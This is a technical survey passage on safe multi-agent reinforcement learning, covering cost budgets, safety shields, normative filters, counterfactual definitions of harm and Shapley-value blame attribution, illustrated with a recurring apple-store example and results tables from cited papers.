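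The constant is ν = 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest amount a single action can change the expected cost relative to the policy's average. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, ν is 39,600. To keep the last term below 0.1, the agents' changes would have to total less than about 0.0000025. The practical version of MACPO, which the theorem doesn't cover, therefore limits the average change over visited states instead of the largest, and it estimates costs from samples. If an update breaks the budget, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost.

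In the original experiments, several agents each controlled part of a simulated robot. Both methods brought costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies, but neither earned more reward on any task than HAPPO, an algorithm that ignores costs. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MAPPO-Lagrangian as easier to implement and quicker on most hard tasks, but unable to guarantee that hard constraints are met.

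### What newer methods add

When a team shares one cost, it is again hard to tell which agents contributed to it. If three robots are pushing a package past an obstacle, one should push it sideways while the other two keep moving it forward. Penalising all three equally for touching the obstacle can leave them stuck. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the cost as follows.

1. They measure how deep the package gets into the obstacle. Whenever the depth reaches a new maximum for the episode, the increase becomes that step's cost.
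2. They compute how strongly a small change in each robot's action at that step would have affected the worst violation in the episode. Call this zᵢ.
3. Robot i's share of the cost is zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ. If the three values are 3, 1 and 1, the first robot bears 60%.
4. Each robot learns from its own share, while the multiplier follows the undivided cost.

The second step requires a simulator whose equations the researchers can differentiate, or many extra simulations. It also ignores direction, so a robot that pulled the package hard away from the obstacle could receive a large share, which measures its influence rather than its fault. Zheng and colleagues list both as limitations.

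These are their results for the package task:

| Method | Reached the goal, one obstacle | No contact, one obstacle | Both, one obstacle | Both, three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL delivered the package without contact about five times as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian, which did no better than an algorithm that ignores the obstacle. But the package touched the obstacle in 18% of SafeDiSTL's episodes, and with three obstacles every method nearly always failed. The gains were clearer in a traffic task with a limit on the number of vehicles in a central district. All three constrained methods nearly eliminated overcrowding, but SafeDiSTL kept 71.4% of the unconstrained traffic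 flow, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

Other work reduces how much real experience agents need, which matters if each violation harms somebody. Shmueli and Shperberg's method, CA-MAMBA, trains agents mostly in a simulator that it learns from real episodes. They tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft, with lost units as the cost. After 100,000 real steps, CA-MAMBA had lower costs than both of Gu's methods in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and budget. In the median case, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed ten to twenty times as many steps to match it, and with 50 times as many, MAPPO-Lagrangian usually did better.

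The learned simulator underestimated real costs in 17 of 18 runs, typically by about a third in the main tests. CA-MAMBA therefore sets its multiplier from real episodes. Even so, no method met a budget of zero after 100,000 steps, and CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 larger budgets. One battle between two groups of eight units, with a budget of zero, shows how much the price matters:

| Price λ | Cost per battle | Battles won |
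|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

When the penalty for violations was set very high, at 5, the agents avoided combat. The cost counts lost units, and also surviving units if enemies remain at the end, so avoiding combat gave the worst possible violation score, the same as losing all eight units.

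In *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), agents warn one another: each predicts whether a violation is near and, if so, posts a short message with its position, its intention and whether it will give way. On tasks with a speed limit, the best policies within budget earned about 7% more reward than those of MAPPO-Lagrangian (1,709 against 1,593). But the average peak cost during training was 231, against 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Patel and Truong consider this acceptable in exchange for faster exploration. It is acceptable in a simulation, but if the cost were C's hunger, C would go hungry while the agents learned.

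### Computing a shield

A shield can prevent violations from the first day of training only if it looks ahead, because an action that is harmless today can make harm unavoidable tomorrow. Suppose somebody fills the store to five apples every second morning, and C eats two a day. A and B can then take only one apple between them in each two-day period without leaving C short. If they each take one on the first day, C still eats two that evening, but only one remains for the second day.

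ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a central shield for all the agents in these steps:

1. The designer writes a coarse model of the world as an automaton. For the store, the day and the number of apples are enough.
2. Software translates the requirement, here "C always has two apples to eat", from temporal logic into a second automaton.
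3. The two automata together define a game between the environment and the agents, which the agents lose if they reach an unsafe state.
4. Working backwards, the software removes every state from which the agents cannot be sure of avoiding an unsafe one. The states that remain form the winning region.
5. While the agents learn and act, the shield lets a joint action through if it keeps them in the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes one that does, changing as few agents' actions as possible, and each agent whose action it changed receives a penalty.

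| Day | Apples in the morning | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | At most one agent takes |
| Second | 3 | At most one agent takes |
| Second | 2 | Nobody takes |
| Second | 1 | Outside the winning region |

If both agents try to take on the first day, the shield has to stop one of them. Stopping either agent changes only one action, so the rule of least interference doesn't determine which one to stop. A shield that always stops B would keep C fed, give A every spare apple, and fine B for each attempt.

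ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the method on robots that have to reach their targets without colliding. Without a shield, raising the penalty for collisions didn't reliably prevent them, and on two maps simple independent learners stopped pursuing their targets. With a central shield, the robots didn't collide on any of the four maps, and on three they earned more reward than with the same algorithm without a shield.

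Computing a single shield for all agents takes exponentially more work as agents are added, and on these maps it failed for more than two. The factored version assigns a small shield to each part of the world, such as a 3-by-3 block of squares, and robots join and leave shields as they move. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. In a test where four robots had to cross to opposite sides, unshielded learners collided about 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes. Shielded learners never collided but earned less reward. Factoring helps most when few agents meet in the same place, since a store that everyone visits would still need one shield to cover them all.

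### Separate shields and their assumptions

A and B could each have their own shield, with no communication between them. B's shield could then allow only actions that are safe whatever A does. Since A might take an apple at any time, B could never take one, and the same would apply to A. C would eat, but the spare apple would go to waste.

For cars driving in a line, such independent shields may not exist, because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, solve this by ordering the agents and letting each shield rely on the guarantees of earlier shields. Each car's shield is built on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it, which that car's own shield ensures. The fixed order prevents circular arguments in which every car is safe only if all the others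 are.

A's shield could guarantee that A never takes from the store on a second day. B's shield relies on this, so it lets B take from the store on a second day if three apples remain, but never on a first day. C always eats, and the agents don't need to communicate. But A gets the first choice, and if it takes from the store on every first day, B gets nothing.

With three cars, two of them learning, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, even after the researchers had cut the range of distances from 200 metres to 50. Computing separate shields took 3 seconds. With ten cars and the full range, one shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine learning cars could use copies of it. People still have to supply the guarantees, and Brorholt and colleagues describe finding them as an art.

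They also trained the cars one at a time, from front to back, so that each learned while the policies that affected it stayed fixed. This removes the drift that usually occurs when several agents learn at once, but it works only if no two agents depend on each other. The score was the total distance between the cars, and lower was better. The shielded cars scored 26,435 with no crashes in the evaluation. The best MAPPO policy, trained with a penalty for unsafe states, scored 16,854 by keeping the cars very close together, at the risk of a crash.

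### Shields that work with probabilities

Sometimes a designer knows only how likely an action is to be safe. A probabilistic logic shield makes risky actions rarer without banning them. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this method from one learner to several. Each agent's shield is a logic program that estimates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the agent's policy π to

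π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s),

where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy.

Suppose B takes on half of the first days at the five-apple store. Taking is then safe for A with probability 0.5, and leaving the store alone is always safe. If A's policy takes with probability 0.6, its average safety is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The shield reduces the probability of taking to 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, which raises the average safety to about 0.79. It removes an action entirely only if the program gives that action zero probability of being safe.

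Chatterji and Acar prove that shielded policies are at least as safe as the originals in expectation, as measured by each agent's own program. Shielded policies aren't guaranteed to be safe at every step. The experiments included social dilemmas and a Stag Hunt, where the "unsafe" actions can simply be uncooperative ones. Shields reduced violations and improved cooperation. Shielding only some of the agents could also make the whole group safer, which is useful for a designer who doesn't control every agent.

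### Filters that reason about norms

The shields above enforce requirements such as "no collisions", but legal and social norms often have exceptions and use terms that need defining. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a normative supervisor, a filter that handles such norms with defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. For example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The supervisor also needs definitions stating that turning right counts as proceeding and that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

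At each step, the supervisor translates the current situation and the norms into a logical theory. A theorem prover determines which actions the norms forbid, and the agent chooses among the rest. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the normative system it violates and allows only those that violate least. A conventional shield has no such fallback outside its winning region, the set of states from which it can guarantee that its specification is met.

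The supervisor needs labels for the current state but no model of how the world changes, so it is easier to set up than a shield but can't look ahead. With only the norm "do not leave C without food today", it would let both agents take apples from the five-apple store on the first day. To prevent this, someone would have to write another norm about the next day.

The supervisor can also grade actions during training. Neufeld punished Pac-Man whenever the theorem prover showed that his chosen action was forbidden. The norms required benevolence, and eating a ghost counted as a violation. Pac-Man learned to leave the ghosts alone whatever the size of the punishment, probably because both training methods gave compliance priority over the score. However, a supervisor that only grades actions does not prevent the agent from breaking norms while it learns.

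Policy fixes repair a policy after training. Adam and Eiter proposed them in 2025, using answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy all of them. The solver looks for the smallest change to the agent's decisions that makes it comply. If A had learned to take on both days at the five-apple store and B never took, changing one of A's two decisions would be enough. According to Neufeld and colleagues, policy fixes need an abstract model of the environment and handle only maintenance obligations, which must hold continuously until a deadline. Later work applied policy fixes to neural networks. The supervisor and policy fixes are both methods for a single agent. With several agents, a minimal fix would again raise the question of whose decision to change.

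### Choosing between a budget and a filter

A cost budget requires less advance knowledge than a shield, because the designer only has to recognise a violation when it happens, not build a model that predicts it. However, agents under a budget learn about violations by committing them. In the one-gatherer example, C went hungry for 12 days before the multiplier was high enough to stop A. A shield would have prevented this, but only if its model included everything that matters. For example, a shield that tracks only the distances between robots does not protect pedestrians.

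Budgets also scale better than shields to large groups, because one multiplier can serve any number of agents and the computation stays manageable. However, it gets harder to work out which agent caused the cost. Central shields soon become impossible to compute as the number of agents grows. Factored and compositional shields can handle more agents, but only where a designer can divide up the space or put the agents in order.

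The two methods fail differently when other agents don't behave as expected. Suppose A and B meet a joint budget of 10% by each taking food in 5.1% of episodes. If B is then replaced by an agent that takes food in half of episodes, C goes hungry in about 53% of them, although A's policy hasn't changed. Further training would raise the penalty until A stopped taking food altogether, and C would still go hungry half the time. A would still meet an individual budget on its own taking, but that budget doesn't guarantee that C eats.

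A central shield avoids this problem as long as every agent's actions pass through it, but a compositional shield is still vulnerable. If A has no shield and takes on a second day, B's shield may let B take the same day, and C goes hungry even though B's shield worked as designed. The probabilistic shield fails more gradually. If B takes every day instead of every other day, it is never safe for A to take on a first day, but a shield using the old estimate still lets A take 43% of the time. Only a shield that assumes the worst about every other agent avoids these errors, and at the store it would never let anyone take the spare apple.

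## Defining harm with a causal model

The budgets and shields of the last section count events such as C going hungry, regardless of their cause. Harm depends on both what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so identifying it takes a causal model. If a storm empties the store overnight, C goes hungry, but neither A nor B has harmed it. If A steals five of C's ten apples, A has harmed C even though C still eats well.

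### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a formula. They start from an account common in philosophy: an action harms someone if that person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. An agent that doesn't do one thing does another, so they name a default action ā for the comparison. Let U be the utility of the person affected, x the circumstances, a the action and y the outcome. The harm is

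h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced. The probability comes from the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the cases where the action helped from cancelling those where it hurt. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm, which an agent can compute before acting. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

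Their main example concerns two medical treatments, and the same numbers fit the store. Suppose the store has enough for C on only half of all days. A can do nothing, which is the default, or help in one of two ways:

- **Share.** A looks for apples to give to C and finds enough on 60% of days. On the other days C still has whatever is in the store.
- **Send.** A sends C to a neighbour who has food on 80% of days but lives too far away for C to get back to the store.

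Sharing leaves C hungry only when A finds too little and the store is empty. If these three kinds of luck are independent, C therefore eats with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same probability as with sending.

| Probability that | Do nothing | Share | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| C eats | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C eats but would have gone hungry by default | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C goes hungry but would have eaten by default | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

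If eating has a utility of 1 and going hungry 0, the second row gives the expected benefit and the third the expected harm. The neighbour has no food on 20% of days, and on half of those the store had enough. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both actions, which equals the gain in welfare over doing nothing. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general. An agent that maximises expected welfare therefore has no reason to prefer sharing, whereas they report that doctors systematically favour its medical equivalent.

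They propose maximising U − λh instead of U, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent then accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it brings more than 1 + λ units of extra benefit. Here, any positive λ makes sharing the better choice. If the neighbour had food on 85% of days, sending would be worth 0.85 − 0.075λ, and the agent would still send C away if λ were below about 0.67.

Harm aversion differs from caution. In another of their examples, an investor expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. An assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80 stake. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty. It scales the investment or cancels it, because it treats ordinary market swings as effects of its own actions. A harm-averse assistant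 whose default is to leave the investment alone never lowers the expected return. But it multiplies the investment by 20 unless its harm aversion, λ, is about 12 or more, so modest harm aversion permits some alarming gambles.

### What outcome statistics cannot show

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as an ordinary reward does. A designer who knows the environment could imitate harm aversion with a factual reward, for instance by adding a penalty when C goes hungry after being sent away. But the paper's central theorem is that no factual objective keeps working under every change of conditions.

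Suppose C has an east neighbour and a west neighbour, each with food on 80% of days. In the first year, the east neighbour runs out only when the store is also empty, and the west neighbour runs out only when the store is full. Sending C east that year does no harm, and sending C west does an expected harm of 0.2. In the second year, the neighbours swap patterns. C eats just as often after each choice as it did in the first year, so a factual reward ranks the two neighbours the same way in both years, even if the agent retrains. In at least one year, it will favour the harmful neighbour or treat the two as equally good.

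In the theorem, an action is strictly harmful if some other action gives at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both action and outcome. It also requires a default action and two other actions whose utilities overlap, so that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. Under these conditions, for every factual objective, maximising it permits a strictly harmful action after some change in how outcomes arise. Maximising U − λh never permits one, for any λ above 0, provided the agent has the right causal model.

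The result shows that such a change exists, but not how likely it is or how much harm would follow. The proof also compares only pairs of options, which leaves out an objective that always chooses the default. That objective does no harm by definition, but an agent following it would never help C either.

Richens and colleagues tested how much harm aversion changes a real decision, using a published model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole fitted to randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the default is no drug. The dose with the best average improvement is 19.3 mg, but with a harm aversion of 100 the chosen dose falls to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2% of the average improvement halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% cuts it by 90%.

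Those percentages refer to a very small amount of harm. With the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. Moving the dose by 2 mg therefore takes a λ of 100. Harm here includes only symptoms being worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects don't count.

### Actual causation and a default utility

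Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a rival account. They replace the default action with a default utility d, a level of welfare that the person could reasonably expect. An action x harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's utility is below d.
2. For some alternative action x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused the actual outcome rather than o′.

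"Caused" has a technical meaning here. To test for causation, one asks what would have happened under x′, optionally holding other variables at their actual values.

In their example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path. There isn't enough time to give Bob, the driver, the ten seconds the system allows for taking over, so the car swerves into a safety fence and Bob is hurt. His utility is 0.5, compared with 1 if he were unhurt and 0 if he had hit the stationary car. Without the swerve, Bob would have had the worse crash. But the test can hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car, in which case not swerving leaves him unhurt. The swerve therefore harmed Bob if d is 1.

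Harm is strict if, with nothing held fixed, the alternative would have turned out at least as well as what happened. Not swerving fails this condition, so the manufacturer can argue that its car harmed Bob justifiably. Bob replies that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict. For Richens and colleagues, the dispute is instead about the default action. The harm is 0 if the default is to do nothing and 0.5 if it is to alert the driver.

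Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as the largest value of

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

over all the alternatives that pass the causal test, where u(o) is the actual utility. For Bob this is 0.5. They also rescore the two treatments. Half of all patients survive untreated. The first treatment cures 60% and leaves the rest as they were, and the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Richens and colleagues put the share of patients harmed at 0 for the first treatment and 10% for the second. Beckers and colleagues put it at 16% and 20%.

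The 16% are patients who die on the first treatment but would have lived on the second (0.2 × 0.8). The 20% are all the patients whom the second treatment kills. If patients' reactions to the two treatments are independent, a fifth of these, or 4% of all patients, would have died under every option. They count as harmed because the treatment killed them before the disease could. Without them, both figures would be 16%, so this account's explanation of the doctors' preference depends on patients who would have died anyway.

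Richens and colleagues object that the first treatment leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would, so being less effective than the second for some patients doesn't make it harmful. This matters in practice because, on the rival account, an action's harm depends on what else is available. It would mean that the first treatment harms nobody until someone invents the second, and then harms 16% of patients. An agent choosing under uncertainty would count as causing harm whenever another available option turned out better.

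The causal test is also slow, because it searches through alternative actions and through sets of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to have only a few variables, each with few values. The dose model does not fit that description, because the dose can take any value, and neither do most environments in which neural networks learn.

Their later paper warns that, under both accounts, expected harm doesn't simply add up across people. A policy that certainly harms one person in a group of ten has the same expected total harm, 1, as a policy that gives each of the ten a 10% chance of the same harm, yet people find it especially troubling to single out a victim. One proposal is to apply a weighting function w to each probability before adding. If w(0.1) is 0.05 and w(1) is 1, the shared risk scores 0.5 and looks better than the certain harm, which scores 1. If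 w(0.1) is 0.2 instead, the shared risk scores 2 and looks worse. Beckers and colleagues note that people sometimes ignore small probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them, so observed attitudes don't determine which weighting to use.

### Is failing to donate a harm?

Suppose A has spare apples and keeps them, and C goes hungry. C would have eaten if A had donated, so a bare comparison with what might have been makes A's inaction a harm. It would also make a harm of every gift that anyone ever decided not to give. Both accounts avoid this through the choice of default:

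| Situation | Default action for A | Default utility for C | Harm done by keeping the apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects A to donate | Keep | 0, as when hungry | 0 |
| A has promised to donate | Donate | 1, as when fed | 1 |

Beckers and colleagues and Richens and colleagues agree that whether withholding something is a harm depends on the default. In Beckers and colleagues' example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. In Richens and colleagues' example, a woman who decides not to give away a set of golf clubs does no harm, but a shop clerk who withholds a set that the buyer has paid for does. Neither definition settles whether failing to donate is a harm, so the designer has to decide by setting the default. The designers of the Ethical Gathering Game made this choice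 when they praised donations and punished wrongful taking, but neither praised nor punished an agent for keeping its surplus.

The default-utility and default-action accounts differ when one agent takes and another merely fails to give. Suppose B takes C's food while A keeps its spare apples. For B's taking to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than C's utility when hungry. But then A has harmed C too, because a donation would have fed it. Richens and colleagues make this objection with a story about a robber who would have been scared off if the victim had been given golf clubs. Default actions allow a separate baseline for each agent, "leave the store alone" for B and "keep your own apples" for A, so that only B does harm. This is an advantage for a designer training several agents. A default utility based on need also fails to count some thefts from the rich as harm. If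 B needs ten apples, has a hundred and loses fifty to A, B is still above the default.

Default actions also have a weakness, because an agent that takes the default does no harm by definition. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline for comparison, which doesn't imply that the action is acceptable, and that "no treatment" is the right baseline here. The answer is fair, but a designer training agents can still choose the wrong default. If the designer uses A's usual behaviour as the default, and A usually takes from the store, then taking counts as harmless.

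### Harm rates in reinforcement learning

The definitions so far concern single decisions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to sequences of them. For an action a and a reference action a′ in state x, let Y(a) and Y(a′) be the outcomes that the same individual would have at that step. They define two measures:

- Harm rate: HR = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x), how often the action makes someone worse off.
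- Harm value: HQ = E[max{0, Y(a′) − Y(a)} | x], how much worse off it makes people on average.

The harm value is expected harm as Richens and colleagues define it, with a′ as the default. In one example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does harm in half the cases. Choosing surgery only the first time gives a total of 29 and does harm in a quarter of the cases.

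The method learns from records of past decisions:

1. Estimate the mean outcome r(x, a) and its standard deviation σ(x, a) for each action in each state.
2. Compute the harm rate as Φ((r′ − r)/s), where r and r′ are the means for a and a′, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s² = σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′.
3. Subtract β · HR from each recorded outcome, where β is the penalty factor.
4. Learn a policy from the adjusted records with fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a function Q(x, a) to the adjusted outcome plus the discounted value of the best next action.

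The harm rate depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between one individual's outcomes under the two actions. If action a is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% when ρ is 0, 16% when it is 0.5 and 0% when it is 1. No record shows both outcomes for the same individual, so Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ.

They prove that, with enough data, the learned policy does about as much harm as the best policy for the chosen β. The proof assumes that the records contain every relevant factor, that ρ is right and that near-ties between actions are rare. This guarantee does not cap harm. Each β corresponds to some budget on the discounted harm rate, but the designer learns which one only after solving the problem.

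In a simulation with simple linear equations, a penalty of 0.1 reduced average harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and the discounted outcome only from 2.304 to 2.264. The supplement gives the penalty for this result as 0.1, but the main text gives it as 0.5. Larger penalties worked less well. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 left harm at 0.043 but lowered the outcome from 1.712 to 0.981, well below the 1.548 that random choices achieved. As printed, the measure of average harm adds up how much worse the treatment would be in each state reached, whether or not the policy chooses it there, which may be why harm never reached zero.

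Li and colleagues also used a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over five years and four combinations of drugs. With ρ at 0.5, they estimated:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.317 | 0.126 |
| Learned with β = 5 | 5.085 | 0.109 |
| Learned with β = 7 | 4.901 | 0.065 |

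The smallest penalty halved the harm rate but lowered the outcome by 12%, and the largest cut the harm rate by 76% but lowered the outcome by 19%. The authors call the outcomes comparable, which is generous. The harm figures also come from the same kind of estimate that the method trains on, so an error in the outcome model would make the result look better than it is. The table is a poor test of sensitivity to ρ, because the harm rates of the unpenalised policy and the recorded treatment are each the same at ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, although the formula for the harm rate depends on ρ.

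A deeper limitation is that the harm rate compares outcomes one step at a time. Richens and colleagues propose an equation for reinforcement learning that does the same, subtracting λh from the reward at every step. Suppose somebody fills the store to five apples every second morning, and C eats two a day. A and B each take one on the first day. C still eats that evening, as it would have if A had taken nothing, so A's harm is 0. On the second day only one apple is left and C goes hungry whatever A does, so A's harm is 0 again. Yet C would have eaten on both days if A had left its apple on the first.

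### Penalising the loss of others' prospects

A simpler measure does look ahead. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for the position in which it leaves others. When its episode ends in state s′, the agent receives

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where r is its own reward, each V is a possible function for the return that others can expect from that state, and P(V) is that function's probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count. This rewards helping as well as not hurting. To count only losses, a variant replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. If A's episode ended after the first day at the five-apple store, A would pay at once for spoiling C's second day.

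In one experiment, two agents in a grid world each have to build a box, and both need the only key to the factory. The second agent follows a fixed policy. A version of the reward for agents acting at the same time gives the first agent its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's. With α₁ at 1, the results were:

| Weight on the other agent, α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
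|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Giving back the key lowers the first agent's return by 1 and spares the other a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers the first agent's return by 8 and spares the other a loss of 8, so it is worthwhile only once α₂ exceeds 1. A very small weight prevents nearly all the damage here, though few situations are likely to be so lopsided.

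The measure does not distinguish sharing from sending. Before A acts, C eats with probability 0.5, so V(s₀) is 0.5. Afterwards, V(s′) is 1 if C eats and 0 if not, and the average of min(V(s′), V(s₀)) is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for both actions. The penalty depends only on the outcome, so the theorem about factual objectives applies to it. The measure also gives doing nothing a score of 0.25, which penalizes A for days when the store was empty anyway.

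Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also note that someone has to supply the value functions, that different agents' returns may not be on the same scale, and that an agent that expects a penalty at the end may avoid finishing. The last problem disappears if every step gives the agent a negative reward, future rewards aren't discounted, and the agent can always reach a terminal state.

### One decision-maker at a time

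None of these results covers several agents learning together. Richens and colleagues' theorem and dose experiment concern one agent taking one action. Li and colleagues study one decision-maker with a fixed set of records. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let one agent learn while the others follow fixed policies. Beckers and colleagues' definition can be used to judge one agent's action in a model that contains many agents, but it involves no learning.

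Extending harm aversion to several learners is harder than adding a penalty for each. In the original two-apple store, with "leave the store alone" as the default, a λ of 2 gives A and B the same fine as in the first section, so they could still settle into an equilibrium where C starves. A larger λ doesn't remove that equilibrium. When B always takes, A's taking does C no further harm, so A's penalty is zero for any λ.

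## Dividing responsibility when several agents cause an outcome

When A and B both take an apple from the two-apple store, either action alone is enough to leave C hungry, so neither agent passes the simple counterfactual test for having caused C's hunger. To assign responsibility to anyone, a measure has to include what A and B could have changed together as well as what each could have changed alone.

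### Shares of blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares ways of dividing the blame when a team does worse than it could. If J(π) is the team's expected return under its joint policy π, and π* is the best joint policy, the shortfall is Δ = J(π*) − J(π). Δ_S is the improvement that a group S could achieve by changing only its own policies. In the store example, let the team's return be 1 if C eats and 0 if not. When A and B both take, Δ_A and Δ_B are 0, but Δ_AB is 1.

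The simplest method, marginal contribution, sets each agent's blame to its own Δᵢ, so A and B get 0 each. The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, instead adds agents to the group one at a time and averages what each one adds over every possible order:

βᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (Δ_S∪{i} − Δ_S),

where n is the number of agents and the sum runs over all groups S without agent i. If A joins first, it adds 0. If A joins after B, it adds 1. The average is one half, and the same goes for B.

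A fine based on these shares removes the bad equilibrium that remained under the harm penalty. Suppose a designer charges a total of w whenever C goes hungry and divides it by the Shapley value. An agent that takes from the store pays w if it is the only one to take and w/2 if the other agent also takes. An agent that doesn't take pays nothing. If w is above 2, not taking is best whatever the other agent does. If n gatherers could all take at once, w would have to exceed n.

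The 2021 paper considers three other methods. The Banzhaf index averages the same differences as the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have put right. Average participation, introduced in the paper, divides each group's Δ_S equally among the members who matter to the result, then averages over all groups.

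In one of their tests, four agents repeatedly choose between two levels of a graph. The team earns 1 at each step if at least m agents are on the lower level and loses 1 otherwise, and all four always choose the upper level. The definitions imply these totals of blame, as a percentage of Δ:

| Method | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 400% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
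| Max-efficient rationality | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Banzhaf index | 50% | 150% | 150% | 50% |
| Average participation | 100% | 73% | 33% | 7% |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the Shapley value always hands out exactly the right total, but it has a cost. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to Δ.
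- Symmetry: agents who contribute equally get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent who adds nothing to any group's Δ_S gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent switches to a policy that serves the team at least as well, its blame does not rise.

The store example shows the conflict. Suppose B always takes from the store. If A does too, efficiency and symmetry require each to have a share of one half. If A leaves the store alone, C still goes hungry, so the team's return is unchanged and performance monotonicity requires A's share to stay at one half. But A now adds nothing to what B could correct alone, so invariance requires A's share to be 0.

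For C's sake, performance monotonicity is the property to give up, because A should not be blamed when it holds back, even on a day when B takes. Giving it up causes problems in other settings. In one experiment, one agent steered and another could override it at a cost. The overriding agent planned using an estimate of its partner's behaviour, and its blame should ideally be lowest when that estimate is correct. This held under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

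Shapley values calculated from a best guess of the agents' policies typically assigned agents too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty about those policies. A cautious version, which assigns the lowest blame compatible with the evidence, never assigned anyone too much but left more of Δ unassigned. The exact calculation is also impractical with many agents, because N agents form 2ᴺ possible groups, over a billion for 30 agents. *MACIE* (2025), which uses Shapley values to explain the behaviour of groups of agents, therefore samples groups at random.

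### Causes in a sequence of actions

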